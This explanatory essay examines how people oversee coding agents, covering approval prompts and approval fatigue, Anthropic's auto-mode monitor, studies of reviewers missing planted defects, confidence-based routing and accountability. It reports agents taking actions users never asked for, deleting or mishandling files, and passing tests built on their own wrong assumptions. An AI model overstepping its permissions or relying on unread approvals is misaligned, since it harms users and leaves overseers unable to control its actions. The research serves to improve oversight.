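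When a reviewer checks the agent's finished work, the new code hasn't yet affected claimants because the agency hasn't installed it. But the commands the agent ran while doing the work have already taken effect.

Users mix approving actions with watching and interrupting. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people watched depended on their trust in the agent, the time they had, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Some also set limits in advance, which is a form of routing.

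### Why a chain of decisions is harder to review

Small error rates add up over a long task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that if an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents repair some mistakes, but a mistake can also make later ones more likely.

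Errors also tend to occur early in a run but become apparent only late. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs, mostly of agents answering questions together rather than writing code. The error that caused the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of them.

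At Marta's agency, the agent might assume early on that a job without an end date in the tax register is current. The programmer approves an edit, a test and another edit, each sensible if the assumption is right. The agent's tests pass because they rest on the same assumption, and the software refuses Marta again. No single approval request would have shown the programmer the mistake, but a written plan might have.

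She could restore the old code in a minute, but she couldn't take back any letters the agent had sent to real claimants to test its work. Restoring an agent to an earlier state can even make things worse, because the agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

### How carefully people approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests they read plans more closely. People can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

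Anthropic also tested whether people reject dangerous commands. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is known as approval fatigue, but it explains only part of the problem, since most testers did not reject the command even early in a session.

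A separate program that checks the agent's actions, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed only six that testers stopped. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point over auto mode alone.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the program blocked.

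Other evidence suggests that many real users don't read approval requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the requests, and three said they read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking.

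Reading the request doesn't always help, either. In 31 reports, it gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

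Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on an automated check. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

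The group with rules received 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for the group asked to approve every action, but its rate of blocking unwanted actions was 20 percentage points lower. Users had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, users had approved 133 when asked. They may have assumed that their rules were protecting them, but the experiment didn't test this.

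### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

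Anthropic thinks experienced users direct their attention better by watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which is consistent with this interpretation.

The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical, noting that experienced users grant agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Interruptions would probably rise even if users were no more vigilant, because users who turn off approval can no longer object when the agent asks and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

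The data can't settle the question because they include how often users stepped in but not how many errors users missed. Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in this claim because such rules would slow down a product it sells, but its tests of dangerous commands support the claim.

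### When to ask first

The best reason to ask before an action is that nobody can undo it. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, c the user's catch rate, L the cost of putting the harm right later and k the cost of asking. Ignoring harmless actions that the user wrongly refuses, asking first is worthwhile when

p·c·L > k

Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, the user catches 13.6% of those, and each request takes her five seconds. She answers about 7,350 requests for every harmful command she stops, which takes about ten hours. Asking her to approve every command is worthwhile only if the damage from a harmful one typically takes more than ten hours to repair. Restoring an edited file usually takes a minute, but rebuilding a deleted database could take weeks.

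Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the agent asked for approval only before irreversible actions, and these included all the harmful ones, the user would review 59 requests for each harmful command she stopped, which would take her about five minutes. She would probably also pay more attention to each request.

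This depends on recognising which actions are irreversible. The command "git reset --hard" can discard a day's uncommitted changes, but it looks no more alarming than dozens of other commands. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents show users whether an action can be reversed. Even then, a user can reverse a mistake only if she notices it in time.

### Looking at finished code and missing the defect

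In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people notice such mistakes. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked. They then ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python.

Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit its code, run their own examples and ask it questions. Before handing in the work, they had to pass a set of automatic checks. The researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect that passed the checks, and in the remaining two it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem.

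In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and refunds. The silent defect was that its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a total above zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, or 39%.

| Average | Silent defects fixed | Silent defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the solution, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
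| How thoroughly they felt they had checked, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. They rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves higher didn't check more than others, so an employer couldn't use the ratings to find its best reviewers.

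Participants who fixed defects spent longer on the task, though some of that time presumably went into the repair. They also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Participants went beyond the required checks in 37 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect. In 23 of these, the extra checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, participants tested for a different problem. In another five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise the defect, and in four they recognised it but failed to fix it.

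Participants readily noticed the obvious defects because the failed checks pointed to them. They couldn't continue until the checks passed, so the experiment gives no comparable fix rate for these defects. After adjusting for task length, participants typed and moved the cursor about as much when the code was correct as when it had silent defects. The researchers don't report how often participants broke correct code, so the false override rate is unknown.

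Skill in Python helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which is some evidence that using agents more does not by itself make people better reviewers. But the experiment tested checking finished work, so experienced users might still be better at knowing when to interrupt.

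An obvious failure may make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came right after an obvious one, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11, but those 11 cases came from only six people. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them their results.

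These were short exercises with planted defects, and one participant admitted checking less because the stakes felt low. People have more reason to be careful at work, but they also have more code to read and probably fewer defects to keep them alert.

### How much work needs a human

An agent can also stop to ask the user a question. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Like any routing by confidence, this works only if the agent is unsure when it is wrong.

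*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study cited by Wang and colleagues, tested agents on medical records rather than code. The agents answered questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to meet the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

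Each agent also stated how confident it was. For each one, the researchers used 375 cases to choose a confidence threshold below which a human would review the answer, then tested that threshold on another 375. If humans review a share h of cases and get a share r of them right, and the agent is right in a share a of the rest, the overall reliability is

(1 − h)·a + h·r

The researchers assumed that r was 90%. Their results imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

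The target was 76%, but the researchers chose thresholds aimed at 81% to leave a margin for chance. If they had picked cases for review at random, either system would have needed a human for about 48% of cases to reach 81%. Routing by confidence therefore reduced the share of cases needing review by roughly 19 percentage points with Sonnet 5 and nine with GPT-5.4.

No human reviewed the cases. GPT-5.4 would have missed the target if reviewers had got less than 80.5% of their cases right, and Sonnet 5 would have missed it below 67.7%. Comparing systems at a single target can also mislead. Two other systems were equally accurate, but the one with more informative confidence scores needed almost twice as much review because it had no usable threshold close to the target. An agency should therefore measure how much review its own system needs at several targets.

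### Who answers for an unread approval

If an agent deletes a database after the user clicks "allow", the log will show that the user approved the action. In Yan's experiment, a log would have shown users approving 133 actions they had never asked for, but not whether they had read the requests or whether reading them would have revealed the danger.

Dissanayake and colleagues argue that giving users final approval isn't enough to make them meaningfully responsible, because they may not understand the work well enough to judge it. One participant knew what the code should produce but not how all of it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the verdict stay with a named person. But it also notes that people can't review more code just because agents produce more, and that even a conscientious person has reason to review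 superficially when the consequences of missing a defect feel remote.

A programmer who has to approve more code than she can read is in much the same position as Cigna's doctors, who signed denials without opening the files. Holding her alone responsible would make her a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failures of a system she had little control over. She should answer for the goal she set and any safeguards she chose to turn off, and her employer for her workload and for giving the agent access to live data.

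The agent's developer should be accountable for the default settings and for what the approval request shows. Anthropic found that testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so it can hardly treat a user's approval as proof that the user understood the risk. In auto mode, the company's program makes more of these decisions, and the user may have no chance to refuse a harmful command that it allows. Anthropic says the program doesn't eliminate risk and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

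Marta's agency could limit the harm by giving the agent a copy of the claims database and no access to the system that sends letters. If the programmer then approved an action without reading it, the mistake might waste their afternoon, but the agent couldn't send anyone a refusal.
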